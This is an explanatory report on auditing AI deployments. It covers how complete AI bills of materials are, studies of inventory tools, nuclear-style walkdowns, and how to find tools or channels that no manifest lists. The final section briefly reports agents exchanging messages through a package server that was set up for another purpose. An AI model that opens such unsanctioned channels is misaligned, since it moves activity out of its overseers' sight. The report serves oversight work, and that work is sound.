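Suppose a customer-service agent has ten components, and its inventory should give the name, version, supplier and fingerprint of each.

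| Component | In the inventory? | Fields filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Web framework | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Database client | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Email tool | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Search tool | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Library that the web framework depends on | No | – |
| Adapter (extra weights that adjust the base model) | No | – |
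| System prompt (standing instructions) | No | – |
| Remote model that screens messages for abuse | No | – |

Field completeness is 24 ÷ 24 = 100%, but component coverage is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. If the firm runs four agents and this is the only one with an inventory, system coverage is 25%. The firm could truthfully report any of these three numbers as its "inventory completeness".

Field completeness can rise when an inventory gets worse. If the entry for the search tool had only one of its four fields, field completeness would be 21 ÷ 24 = 87.5%. Deleting that entry would return it to 100% but reduce component coverage to 50%. An auditor should be wary of a target based on field completeness alone.

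### 97,940 inventories from Hugging Face

The largest study of AIBOMs, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), measured field completeness. Of the 2,942,466 public models recorded on Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download models, it covered the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3%. The researchers generated an AIBOM for each with a tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The tool reads a model's public page, including its model card (the publisher's description of the model), and puts what it finds into a standard format.

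The same tool scores each AIBOM out of 100. For each category, it divides the number of fields present by the number expected and multiplies the result by the category's weight.

| Category | Points available | Average score in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic component information, such as name and licence | 20 | 82% |
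| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| External references, such as source code and papers | 10 | 68% |

The tool then deducts 10% of the score for two or three missing critical fields, 20% for four or more, and a further 5% for five or more missing "important" fields. The weighted category averages add up to about 57 points, while the reported mean is 54.3. The difference is close to 5%, so most of the AIBOMs probably received the smallest penalty. The best score was 68.7, which 269 models shared.

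Some of the least complete fields would be important in an audit. Only 39% of the AIBOMs named any dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. The others would still count as complete under a measure that only checks whether fields are filled.

Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were absent from every AIBOM. The tool probably doesn't extract those fields, because model cards are meant to describe intended use and it is unlikely that every publisher in a sample of this size left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the tool's scores correctly. Comparing those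 100 with the original model cards would have shown how many of the missing fields were due to the tool.

The metadata category has a similar pattern. The tool filled the same two of the category's five fields for nearly every model, so nearly every model scored 40%. Because the score barely varies among almost 98,000 models, it probably reflects the tool's behavior more than the publishers'.

How complete an AIBOM is depends partly on the model's publisher. Among models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% of the AIBOMs gave technical limitations, compared with 7% among models with neither. An auditor with many models to examine might start with those that have neither, since their documentation is generally thinner.

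None of these scores measures how many components are missing. The tool starts from one named model and scores how well the model's page describes it. It has no list of what went into the model, so it cannot detect an omission. A publisher who trained a model on five datasets and named only one has filled in the dataset field, just like a publisher who trained on one dataset and named it. A publisher also loses no points for leaving out an adapter.

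The study doesn't measure system coverage, because the researchers generated an AIBOM for every model in it and did not count how many publishers supply their own.

### Software inventories compared with a true list

Measuring component coverage requires a list of what is actually in the system. Researchers have such lists for ordinary software because package managers, the programs that install code libraries, record what they install. Many of these records are lockfiles, which give the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages depend on. AI systems also contain ordinary software, so coverage results for it apply directly to part of an AIBOM.

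In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used inventory tools on popular GitHub projects, 2,050 in JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust. They reinstalled each project to get a fresh lockfile, since the developers' own copy might be missing or out of date. They then calculated the share of packages in the lockfile that each tool had listed, averaged over the projects.

| Tool | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed | Listed packages with name, version and identifier |
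|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 100% |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

Syft and Trivy left out more than half of the JavaScript packages, but every package they listed had a name, a version and an identifier. An auditor who checked only those fields would have given Syft, Trivy and cdxgen perfect scores. None of the three tools named a supplier for any package, and only cdxgen supplied fingerprints for most of them.

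The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test the software but which don't run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Its coverage is 31% if both kinds are counted and 100% if only production packages are.

Either scope can be sensible. A list of production packages is enough to show what a running agent contains. Someone investigating whether an attacker tampered with the agent before release also needs the development packages, because attackers have targeted those too. But Syft was inconsistent in its scope, and listed every package of both kinds in projects that used two other package managers. Prado and colleagues propose a standard label for each component's scope, so that readers could filter the list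 themselves.

Two of the discrepancies they traced come from simple faults in the tools' rules. When Trivy excluded a development package from one type of lockfile, it failed to exclude the packages underneath it, which then appeared in the inventory as if the project used them directly. The tool cdxgen skipped folders with certain names, including "examples", "docs" and "tests". This accounts for every Rust package it missed. An auditor who knows this can look in those folders.

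The tools did much worse without a lockfile. Syft and Trivy produced an empty inventory for every project. For Rust, cdxgen read only the file in which programmers declare the packages they want, and its coverage fell to 3.2%. A reader could take an empty inventory to mean that the software has no outside components, so an auditor should check that the tool had a file it could read before accepting one.

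### Finding components and avoiding false ones

Researchers usually call component coverage "recall". A tool could reach 100% recall by listing every package in existence, so researchers also check occurrence by reporting precision, the share of listed components that are real.

A component inventory can be mostly accurate and still be incomplete. *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java* (2023) reports that one tool had a precision of 92% and a recall of 66%, so almost everything it listed was correct, but it missed about a third of the components. An auditor who only picked entries from its inventory and looked for them in the software would have found few errors and would not have noticed the missing components.

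Rabbi, Champa and colleagues (2024), in *SBOM Generation Tools Under Microscope*, compared four tools on 50 JavaScript projects. They took the true list of components from a command that prints everything the package manager has installed. Recall ranged from 76% for ORT to 97% for cdxgen, and precision from 75% for ORT to almost 100% for cnn. Syft found 86% of the components, about twice its share in Prado and colleagues' study, but the projects, the tool's version and the true list all differed, so the two results aren't comparable.

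The averages also don't show how the tools failed. Rabbi and colleagues calculated accuracy for each project as the number of correct entries divided by the total of correct, false and missing ones. ORT had the highest median accuracy of the four tools, 99%, but the lowest mean, 74%. It produced an empty inventory or none for 11 of the 50 projects and often did very well on the other 39, so an auditor would learn more from the number of failures than from the average.

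Using a second tool can help because different tools miss different components. On one project, cnn scored 20% and cdxgen 8%, while ORT and Syft both scored above 95%. An auditor who had run only cdxgen, the tool with the best average recall, would have had a very poor inventory of that project. Comparing two tools' lists would have revealed the problem. Under some assumptions, an auditor can also use the overlap to estimate how many components both tools missed.

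Repeating a run with the same tool is much less useful. Rabbi and colleagues ran the same tool twice on every project and found that the two inventories matched, apart from serial numbers and timestamps. A tool whose rules cause it to miss a component will normally miss it again.

The number of entries in an inventory is a poor measure of its completeness. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's inventory tool listed more Python and Java components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's had better precision and recall for both languages. Duplicates can also inflate the count. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes a comparison of four tools in which an average of 13.7% of the libraries in Microsoft's Python inventories were duplicates.

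Most of these studies report some shortfall. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of seven tools on 50 popular Rust projects, in which the inventories consistently contained fewer components than the package manager's record. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found only moderate accuracy in detecting Python packages and poor accuracy for details such as suppliers and licences. In Prado and colleagues' study, Syft scored 100% on Rust, which shows that a tool can do much better when it reads a fresh lockfile and its scope matches the researchers'.

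### How true is the true list?

The reference list used to check an inventory can also be incomplete. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy matched the reference list completely when given lockfiles, but that list came from the same lockfiles. The result shows that the tools copied the lockfiles accurately, and it would have been the same even if the software contained many components that no lockfile mentioned.

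Code that a programmer copied into a project by hand is a common example of a component missing from the lockfile, because it never passes through the package manager. Prado and colleagues found that cdxgen looks for such code by searching filenames for names and version numbers. This produced 786 entries that weren't in the lockfiles. Some were probably real components, such as a copy of the jQuery library, while others were nonsense, such as a package called "for" with the version number "license". A researcher who treats the lockfile as a complete list of components has to count the jQuery entry as an error.

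Even a package manager's list of ordinary packages can be wrong. The Rust Project's *Stabilize Cargo SBOM precursor* says that the standard command for reporting a Rust project's dependencies gives a dependency tree that is inaccurate in several ways.

An alternative is to build a test project and control what goes into it. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes and combines both approaches, using real-world test cases with known contents. Zhang and colleagues describe a Java test with components that the product used, components that it contained but didn't use, and components that its files declared but it didn't contain. A good tool should distinguish all three, but they found that the five tools they tested did not do so reliably.

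An auditor can test a developer's inventory process by adding an adapter and a copied library to a copy of the AI system, running the process and checking whether both appear in the inventory. This shows whether the process can find those kinds of component, but not what else is in the real system.

Matching the two lists also takes care, as it does with logs, because one component can appear under different names. One JavaScript project installed a modified package under the name of the original, "react-dom". Two tools reported that name and the third reported the modified package's real name, so a simple comparison would have counted one component as two. Prado and colleagues converted such names to a common form before calculating coverage. In an AI inventory, the same model may appear under the name its publisher gave it, a shortened name in a settings file and the name of the folder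 that holds its weights. If the auditor can get a fingerprint of the weights, it would show whether these names refer to the same model.

### Components that AI adds

No package manager keeps a true list of the other parts of an AI system, but three kinds of evidence can help construct one. File scans examine stored code and data, build records show what went into the software or model, and run-time observation shows what the system loads or contacts while it runs.

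Researchers have built tools of each kind for ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues describe sbom-ctl, which traces the components a build uses, including ready-made and embedded ones. Another tool runs software in an isolated container and looks for components that the software's package files don't declare. These methods would find different parts of an AI system.

| Component | File scan | Build or training record | Run-time observation |
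|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | Yes, if the tool reads the right files | Yes, if the build installed it | Yes, if the run loads it |
| Adapter | Yes, if it has its own file | Yes, even if someone merged it into the model | Yes, if the system loads it separately |
| System prompt | Yes, if it is in the scanned files | Only if it is part of the release | Yes, in the request to the model |
| Remote model | Only the name in the settings | Only the name at the time | The service contacted, but not the weights |
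| Training data | Only if the developer stored it with the model | Yes, for the training runs it covers | No |

Adapters can change a base model's behaviour considerably, but they are easy to overlook because they can be small compared with the model. A scan can find an adapter that has its own file. But a developer can also merge the adapter into the base model and save the result as one set of weights, which leaves no separate file to find. The fingerprint of the merged weights will differ from that of the published base model, so an auditor can tell that someone changed the model, but would need the build record to find out how.

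A scan of the code would find a system prompt stored there, but would miss one stored in a database or on a server that the harness contacts at the start of each run. A record of the requests that reach the model, like the one Dai and colleagues' proxy kept, shows the prompt that the harness sent. The prompt may vary between users, so one captured request is weak evidence about the prompts in other requests.

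An inventory entry for a remote model can become wrong without anyone at the firm changing anything. Suppose the firm's settings specify a model called "assistant-latest" and the provider replaces the model behind that name on 12 March. The settings, the inventory and the network address stay the same. If the provider returns a dated version name with each reply, the harness can log it and the auditor can find the date of the change. Otherwise, the firm could send the same test questions every day and watch for differences, but normal variation in the answers might hide a small change or suggest one that never happened. Under the G7 guidance, the firm would record the version as unknown, so readers at least know about the gap.

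Training data is the hardest component to recover after training. A finished model doesn't contain a list of the texts it learned from, and watching it run won't produce one. The auditor has to rely on training records, such as the data-loading code, storage access logs and invoices from data suppliers.

Run-time observation also misses components that the system doesn't use while it is being observed. If the agent calls a second model only to write a monthly report, a week of monitoring may miss that model, but a scan of the settings would probably find it. In the invented customer-service agent, a scan could find the missing library and perhaps the adapter, while a day of monitoring should find the system prompt and the screening service.

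### Signing an inventory during training

If nobody can reconstruct the training data later, it makes sense to record it during training. AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues describe briefly, generates a signed AIBOM as a model trains, recording the datasets, details of the model and the computing environment, and fingerprints of the files. It also includes in-toto attestations, which are signed statements about the steps in making a piece of software.

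This is better evidence than an inventory compiled from memory six months later. With the fingerprints, an auditor can check that a dataset the developer hands over is the one listed in the AIBOM, and that the model in use is the one the recorded run produced.

But the signature, like a seal on a log, covers only what the recorder captured. Suppose a developer trains a model on dataset C without the recorder, then turns the recorder on and trains the resulting weights further on datasets A and B. The AIBOM will have a valid signature and accurately list A, B and the fingerprint of the starting weights, but it will omit C.

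An auditor can look for undocumented training runs by treating the starting weights as a component that needs its own inventory. If the weights match a published model, the auditor can check that model's documentation next. If they match no published model and have no AI bill of materials (AIBOM), the auditor can ask about the earlier training run that produced them. Repeating this for each set of starting weights should lead back to either a run that began from random weights or a gap in the records.

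An inventory can also omit the components of a dataset. If the developer combined three sources into one file before training, the recorder may list only that file and its fingerprint. That entry is accurate but leaves out the sources. The auditor would need a record of how the developer prepared the file, so recording has to begin before training.

The training AIBOM also doesn't cover changes made after training. It will still verify if someone adds an adapter, a system prompt or a tool at deployment. The auditor can detect changed weights by comparing fingerprints, but this won't reveal a new system prompt, which doesn't change the weights.

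Other projects try to protect the recorder itself from tampering. Erfan and colleagues mention Atlas, which uses protected areas of the processor and public logs to record a model's history, and AICert, which ties the training settings, dataset fingerprints and outputs to a proof from the hardware. These designs make a run's record harder to falsify, but they don't show that the developer used the recorder for every run, so an auditor would still want to compare the recorded runs with the total computing time.

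### Systems with no inventory at all

An organisation may have excellent inventories for the systems it knows about and none for the others. To measure system coverage, the auditor needs a list of systems from a source other than the inventories.

Suppose a firm has an inventory for each of the 12 AI systems in its register, so it reports 100% coverage. An auditor checks payments to model providers, the accounts that hold access keys for their services, and the list of machines with accelerators, and finds 15 systems, including all 12 in the register. System coverage is therefore at most 12 ÷ 15 = 80%. It could be lower because a free service, or a small model on an employee's laptop, might not appear in any of the three sources.

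The three missing systems may not resemble the other 12. A firm is likely to list the product it sells but omit a trial that a research team never switched off, or an AI feature a supplier added to existing office software. For an AI developer, the missing systems could include internal coding agents with access to the company's code, which may matter more to an auditor than a public chatbot.

As with logs, a narrower scope can raise the score. If the firm counts only products that customers use, the three missing systems no longer count and the figure returns to 100%. The firm can also merge several agents into one "platform" with a single inventory. The auditor should set the definition of a system and the date before counting, then check whether each inventory describes the system as it runs now.

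## How does a walkdown compare a running system with its design documents?

In a walkdown, engineers take the design drawings to the system and check it item by item to see whether the drawings still describe it. Nuclear inspectors do this routinely, and defence engineers have a similar inspection for newly built equipment. An auditor can use methods from both to inspect an AI deployment.

### Routine inspections at nuclear plants

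The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the country's power reactors. Under its procedure *Equipment Alignment* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, inspectors check that safety systems are ready to work, with valves in the right position and power where the equipment needs it. They do at least eight partial walkdowns and one complete walkdown a year at most sites. A partial walkdown should take about seven hours and covers the portions of a system that inspectors choose, while a complete one should take about 16 hours and covers every part they can normally reach.

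The NRC has made these inspections fewer and longer. The version of NRC's *Equipment Alignment* that took effect in January 2019 required 12 partial walkdowns of four hours each and two complete walkdowns. NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2023) required 10 partial walkdowns and one complete walkdown.

Inspectors choose systems by risk, which depends on the state of the plant that week. If one emergency diesel generator is out of service, for example, the equipment that relies on the other generator becomes a good candidate. Equipment that staff have recently modified, repaired or realigned is also a good candidate. The NRC warns inspectors that the riskiest item may be the electrical supply a backup system needs, rather than the backup system itself.

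Before the walkdown, inspectors work out the correct arrangement from documents such as piping drawings, operating procedures, vendor manuals and lists of the proper position of each valve, switch and breaker. They then compare the equipment with these documents, check that the labels in the plant match the names on the drawings, and make sure no stray equipment or debris is in the way.

Inspectors pay particular attention to temporary modifications, which are an obvious way for a plant and its drawings to diverge. They check that each modification matches its paperwork and appears on the control-room drawings. If staff have removed one, inspectors check that the original arrangement has been restored.

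When inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask whether it left a system unable to do its job while the plant was relying on it. They also look at the plant's corrective action program, in which staff record problems and track repairs. In its 2011 version of the procedure, the NRC (2011) told inspectors to sample the program's records during each complete walkdown and to include alignment problems in systems they were not inspecting. A valve in the wrong position is therefore also evidence of how well the plant's own checks work.

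Plants don't have to open normally inaccessible areas for inspectors, who may review written reports, photographs or video of them instead. For those areas, the NRC depends on records that the plant's operator made.

### The walkdowns after Fukushima

In March 2012, a year after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the NRC asked operators to do walkdowns at all US sites to check their protection against earthquakes. The operators had to confirm that equipment met the requirements under which the NRC had licensed each plant, and find anything that had deteriorated. They followed guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body.

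There wasn't time to inspect everything, so EPRI designed a sampling procedure. The May 2012 draft of EPRI's *Seismic Walkdown Guidance* (2012) sets out four steps for choosing the main list of equipment:

1. Keep only items with a formal earthquake requirement, because the others have no standard to compare them with.
2. Remove items that other programmes already inspect regularly, such as building structures and major piping.
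3. Keep items that help to shut the reactor down safely or contain its radioactivity.
4. From the remainder, choose a varied sample that covers different systems, types of equipment and environments, and includes major new or replacement equipment.

EPRI expected this to produce about 90 to 120 items. A second, shorter list covered the pool that stores spent fuel. It included only a sample of the ordinary equipment, but every item whose failure could let the water fall to the top of the fuel within 72 hours.

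The draft also recommended choosing accessible items with visible anchorage (the bolts and fittings that hold equipment to the building) wherever possible. This was practical, since inspectors can't easily look inside a live electrical cabinet, but it could make the sample unrepresentative if hard-to-reach equipment is in worse condition. If an inaccessible item had to stay on the list, the operator needed a plan for inspecting it later.

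At least two trained engineers inspected each item together and had to agree on the result. They looked for loose or missing bolts, corrosion, cracked concrete, and nearby objects that could fall on the equipment. For at least half of the anchored items, they also compared the anchorage with drawings or test reports. If they couldn't find the documents for an item, EPRI required further evaluation.

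The engineers then did an "area walk-by," a quicker visual check of the rest of the room. In a very large hall, they looked at roughly the surrounding 35 feet.

NRC inspectors checked a small part of this work. Under NRC's *Inspection of Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 2.3 Seismic Walkdowns* (2012), they accompanied the operator for two to four items at each site and walked down another one to three themselves. For those, they could review the operator's completed checklist or fill in a blank one and compare the two. Filling in a blank checklist is the better test of the operator's work because the inspector doesn't start from the operator's answers.

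The NRC did not expect its inspectors to judge whether the equipment list was adequate, although they could note clear deficiencies. Anyone adapting the method to look for missing items would have to make judging the list part of the inspectors' job.

### What the nuclear walkdowns found

Operators entered nearly 1,700 items from the seismic walkdowns into their corrective action programs and had closed about half of them by the time they reported, according to a conference presentation, *The NTTF 2.3 Seismic Walkdowns of US NPPs* (2013). Flanders, Chokshi and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Gained from Post-Fukushima Reviews of Seismic and Flooding Hazards*, describe all the items as having very low safety significance and give missing bolts, corrosion and open hooks as examples. They attribute the low significance to the many seismic walkdowns that plants had already done under earlier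 programs.

Nearly half of the items came from walk-bys, although there were only a third as many walk-bys as equipment walkdowns. The presentation lists 748 items from walk-bys and 803 from equipment walkdowns. Of the 748, 206 were objects or systems that could damage equipment in an earthquake, for example by hitting it or causing a fire or flood, and 136 were housekeeping problems such as temporary installations and portable equipment. A scaffold left beside a pump would not be on an equipment list, so an engineer who looked only at listed items could miss it.

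For another 134 of the walk-by items, almost one in five, nobody could tell from the operators' reports what the problem was. This is a good reason for an auditor to describe what they saw as well as noting that they saw a problem.

Plants carried out flooding walkdowns at the same time, though they had much less experience of them. According to Flanders and colleagues, the walkdowns revealed inadequate seals around areas that had to stay dry, incomplete procedures, and emergency actions that staff could not finish in the time the safety documents allowed. As part of the method, staff walked through each manual procedure to check that they had the people, tools and time it required. Examining only the equipment would not have shown that a procedure was too slow.

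### Defence engineers and the first built item

The defence equivalent of a walkdown is the physical configuration audit. The US Defense Acquisition University's guide *Physical Configuration Audit* defines it as a formal examination of a system's "as-built" configuration against its technical documentation. It usually takes place after a system has passed its operational tests and before full-rate production begins, when correcting a fault is still relatively cheap.

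Engineers take an item that represents what the factory will produce, and may disassemble it, inspect the parts and reassemble it. For software, they examine the design documents, program listings and support documents in detail. When they have resolved the discrepancies, the documents become the product baseline, an agreed description that they can change only through a formal process.

The engineers allow for errors in the drawing as well as in the system. PPI's *Configuration Audit Summary Report* describes a standard report format in which a discrepancy can come from the item, the documents or both. Reports in this format include marked-up copies of the documents.

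For commercial off-the-shelf equipment, AcqNotes' *Major Reviews* recommends checking only that the model or part numbers match the parts list on the drawing. An AI auditor can similarly check only the name and version of a remote model.

A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, also distinguishes these audits from verification, the continuing work of checking the original configuration and each approved change. According to the handbook, the more confidence the government has in a contractor's verification, the easier the audit should be. That is reasonable when both sides want a working aircraft, but an auditor looking for omissions should be more reluctant to reduce the inspection just because the developer's own records look thorough.

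### A walkdown for an AI deployment

An AI auditor can combine the two practices in five steps. The auditor can't use the nuclear figures to estimate how many gaps this would find in an AI system, because the nuclear inspectors were examining physical equipment, mainly for earthquake hazards.

1. **Freeze the documents.** Before the inspection, obtain the architecture diagram, tool manifest, component inventory and access list, and take a fingerprint of each file. This prevents the developer from correcting the diagram after learning what the auditor found.
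2. **List what the design shows.** Include every model, service, data store, credential, network route and logging point (a place where software writes to a log). Decide what counts as one item, since a service may run as 200 identical copies.
3. **Locate each item in the live system.** Record the evidence as well as the result. A name in a settings file shows that someone meant to use a component, while a running process or an open connection is evidence that the system uses it.
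4. **Start from the live system and look for items that the design lacks.** Examine running processes, stored data, active credentials and network connections, and try to match each to the list.
5. **Classify each difference.** It is a document error if the developer approved the system's actual state but the document describes it wrongly, an unapproved change if someone altered the system without permission, and an unknown if the evidence doesn't settle which.

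The third step tests occurrence, and the fourth tests completeness, which is harder because there is no checklist to follow. A practical way to begin, borrowed from the walk-by, is to examine whatever shares a machine, account, network or credential with each documented item. This will also turn up some undeclared tools the agent can reach, although finding those systematically takes other methods.

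Logging points need a live test because software can have a log file without writing anything to it. The auditor can trigger a harmless event that contains a unique phrase and then search the log for that phrase. If the phrase appears, the log was recording that kind of event at that moment.

In a deployment with thousands of items, the auditor will have to sample. EPRI's treatment of the fuel pool suggests checking every item that could do severe damage on its own, such as a credential that can move money, and sampling the others. The NRC's warning about electrical supplies also applies to log collectors. If twenty services send their logs through one collector, a fault in it could leave gaps in all twenty logs, so the auditor should give it high priority.

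### A refund agent with twelve documented items

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The design documents show twelve items, and the auditor looks for each one in the live system.

| Kind | Items in the design | Evidence in the live system | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Chat model; fraud-screening model | A captured request names the chat model and the reply gives the expected version. There is no sign of the screening model | 1 of 2 |
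| Services | Harness; refund tool | Both are running, and their files match the approved release | 2 of 2 |
| Data stores | Order database; conversation memory | The auditor's test customer appears in both | 2 of 2 |
| Credentials | Model-provider key; database password; payment key | The harness and refund tool used all three during a test refund | 3 of 3 |
| Network routes | To the model provider; to the payment company | The gateway recorded traffic on both during the test refund | 2 of 2 |
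| Logging points | Harness log | The test refund appears in the log | 1 of 1 |

The auditor finds eleven of the twelve. They then list everything running or stored in the agent's hosting account and find two items that are not in the design. One is a second copy of the order database. The other is a small service that resubmits failed refunds to the payment company and writes no log.

The diagram still shows the screening model because of a document error. A change record from 12 May shows that a manager approved replacing the model with a fixed limit on refunds, but nobody updated the diagram. The auditor needs that record because the test refund alone could not rule out a model that screens only large refunds. The error can still matter if, for example, the shop tells its bank that a model screens every refund, which has been false since the model was removed.

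The second database is an unapproved change. An engineer says she copied the data in March to test a report and forgot to delete it, and there is no change request. The auditor should find out who has used the copy, since the harness log would not show anyone reading customer data from it.

The retry service is an unknown because it has no change record and none of the current staff remembers starting it. Someone may have approved it under a name that nobody has searched for, or a former employee may have set it up without asking. The auditor should save a copy of its program and settings before anyone switches it off, because an engineer could otherwise destroy the best evidence by accident.

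Because of this retry service, a refund that the harness log lists as failed may still have gone through later. The log lists 38 failed refunds in June, and each entry accurately describes what happened when the harness tried. But the payment company's record shows that 31 of them later went through, so an auditor who relied on the log would have undercounted the money that left the shop. The refund tool and the retry service use the same payment key, so the payment company can't tell which of them sent a particular refund. A record of which program opened each connection could show this.

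The two directions also produce different percentages. The auditor located 11 of the 12 documented items, or 92%. The design documents list 11 of the 13 items the auditor found in the live system, or 85%. Only the second figure measures component coverage, and it is an upper limit.

The developer could make all three differences disappear by redrawing the diagram. A second walkdown would then find a match, even if nobody had reviewed the retry service. The auditor should therefore keep the frozen diagram and the list of differences, and ask for evidence that an authorized person approved or removed each item.

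### When the system changes during the inspection

Physical plants also come to differ from their design documents. According to NRC's *Design Bases Inspection (Team)*, modifications can make an ageing plant's design bases obsolete or difficult to determine. Plant equipment is unlikely to change during an inspection, but a software team may release a new version every hour. If an auditor takes three hours to list the processes, credentials and network rules, the list could mix details from four versions of the system and match none of them.

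The auditor can capture a snapshot of the running processes, file fingerprints, permissions, network rules and scheduled jobs within a few minutes, then take as long as necessary to compare it with the design. Under the Illinois audit law, a developer may be able to stop the auditor from taking the snapshot away. In that case, the auditor can ask to keep a fingerprint of the snapshot, which would at least show if someone later replaced it.

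Snapshots often miss components that run briefly. If a service runs for five minutes every night, a snapshot at a random time has a 5 in 1,440 chance of catching it, or about 0.35%, and the auditor would need roughly 860 such snapshots for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Reading the list of scheduled jobs and the hosting platform's history of what started and stopped is much more efficient, although that history is itself a log and may have gaps.

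Frequent changes also produce many harmless errors in the documents, which can hide the important differences. Some teams reduce these errors by deploying the system from configuration files and generating the diagram from the same files. The diagram is then likely to match what the files created, but it won't include a service that someone started by hand. A diagram generated from the live system is useless for this test, because it would automatically include the retry service and there would be no difference to find.

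### Items without a location

An inspector who enters a room can see a scaffold they weren't looking for, but an auditor who queries a system sees only what the query covers. For example, a list of the machines in one of the hosting company's regions omits any machines in other regions and gives no sign that they exist.

"The same room" also has no fixed meaning in software. The second database might share a password with the original but run in a different country. An auditor who searches only the same machine would miss it, so the search is worth repeating by account, credential and network connection.

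Software is easier to inspect than a power plant in one respect, because an auditor can compare every byte of a program or a set of weights with the approved version in seconds, whereas a nuclear inspector usually judges a bolt's condition from the outside. But the auditor also has to confirm that the system is actually using that file.

### Looking through the developer's own console

Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can look at a valve directly, an AI auditor usually relies on what the developer's own software displays. That display may be incomplete even if the developer doesn't intend to hide anything. For example, an administrator might give the auditor a login that shows only three of the firm's four hosting accounts because the fourth belongs to another department.

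The auditor can reduce this dependence by personally writing and running the queries, using a read-only credential that covers every account, and saving the raw results before anyone formats them. If an outside company hosts the system, the auditor can ask it directly for a list of the developer's accounts and active services. If the list is unavailable, the hosting invoice may be enough to show that a fourth account exists.

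If the developer owns the data centre, there may be no outside host. The auditor could then choose a few machines, watch staff shut them down, and then read their disks with a separate computer, much as defence engineers take apart a sample item. This avoids relying on the machines' own software to report what they contain. But shutting them down interrupts the service and erases anything held only in memory.

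A developer with a week's notice of a visit could stop the retry service and restart it afterwards. Repeated unannounced checks make that harder. If an undocumented service runs on one day in four, there is an 82% chance that at least one of six checks on random days will fall on a day when it runs (1 − 0.75⁶).

A surprise visit may still give some warning, because staff can see a new login and stop a service within seconds. The NRC's checks on the seismic walkdowns were carried out by its resident inspectors, who are based at the plants. The nearest equivalent for software is standing read-only access, with queries running at times only the auditor knows.

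A developer may refuse some of this access for good reasons, such as protecting customers' data. The auditor can then keep the item on the list, marked as inaccessible and with a date for inspecting it, as was done in the seismic walkdowns. At the nuclear plants, the reports on some inaccessible areas did not reach the NRC until March 2015, more than two years after most of the other reports.

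## How can an auditor find tools and channels that no manifest lists?

A walkdown can reveal a service that the design documents omit. It is less useful when the documents list a service for one purpose and agents use it for another. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a server that the company had set up to supply software packages. To find channels like this, an auditor has to check not only the tool manifest but also what the harness gives the model and what the agent's accounts and network connections allow.

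### Declared, offered and reachable tools

An auditor needs a separate list for each of these:

- **Declared tools** are the ones in the tool manifest.
- **Offered tools** are the ones whose definitions the harness sends to the model during a run. A definition consists of a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the parameters the tool accepts.
- **Reachable tools** are all the programs, services and data stores that the agent can use, given its permissions, credentials and network routes. Nobody need have intended them as tools.

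Suppose the manifest of a firm's reporting agent lists a document search, a spreadsheet editor and a command shell. The harness's list of available tools includes all three, plus a calendar tool that an employee installed in June. Neither list includes the payroll database, which the agent can reach because the shell can open a file that contains the database password.

The list of tools that a harness offers can differ between runs. In the OpenClaw-type assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied, the harness reassembles the tool descriptions for each event, such as a user's message or a scheduled task. An auditor who examines only daytime chats could therefore miss a tool that the harness offers only for a nightly job.

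### A shell with a perfect manifest entry

A command shell runs any command it receives as text. Its manifest entry might contain the name "run_command", one text parameter and the description "runs a command on the agent's machine". The entry is accurate and every field is filled in, but an auditor would learn very little from it about what the agent can do.

A shell is much harder to assess than an email tool with fields for a recipient and an attachment, because what a shell can do depends on which programs the machine has, which files the account can open and which servers accept its connections. If the machine has 900 programs, the manifest's single entry for the shell stands for at least 900 tools, and the agent can write more.

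OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The computer environment for its research agents included a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The company controlled network access separately and varied the settings between workloads. An auditor with only a list of those four tools could not have worked out what a particular agent could reach.

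For a general-purpose tool, the auditor can ask the developer to list in the manifest the account the tool runs under, the folders it can change, the network destinations it can contact and the credentials it can read. Restricting a shell to a short list of commands also helps, but only if none of those commands can start other programs, as many build tools can.

### Comparing the manifest with what the model receives

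To find which tools the model is offered, the auditor can record the harness's requests to the model, as Dai and colleagues did with their proxy, and extract the tool definitions. The auditor should then look for tools that appear in the requests but not in the manifest, and the reverse, and compare the parameters of tools that appear in both. A new optional parameter that sends a copy of a report to another address can matter as much as a new tool.

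The auditor can also request tool definitions directly from the servers that supply them. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A separate program, called an MCP server, sends the harness a list of tools and runs them on request. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a simple program that connected to 100 such servers and retrieved 1,856 tool definitions. The study excluded projects that generate their definitions at run time, and a single request is least informative for those projects. A server may also send the auditor's account a different list from the agent's, so recorded requests to the model are better evidence of what it received.

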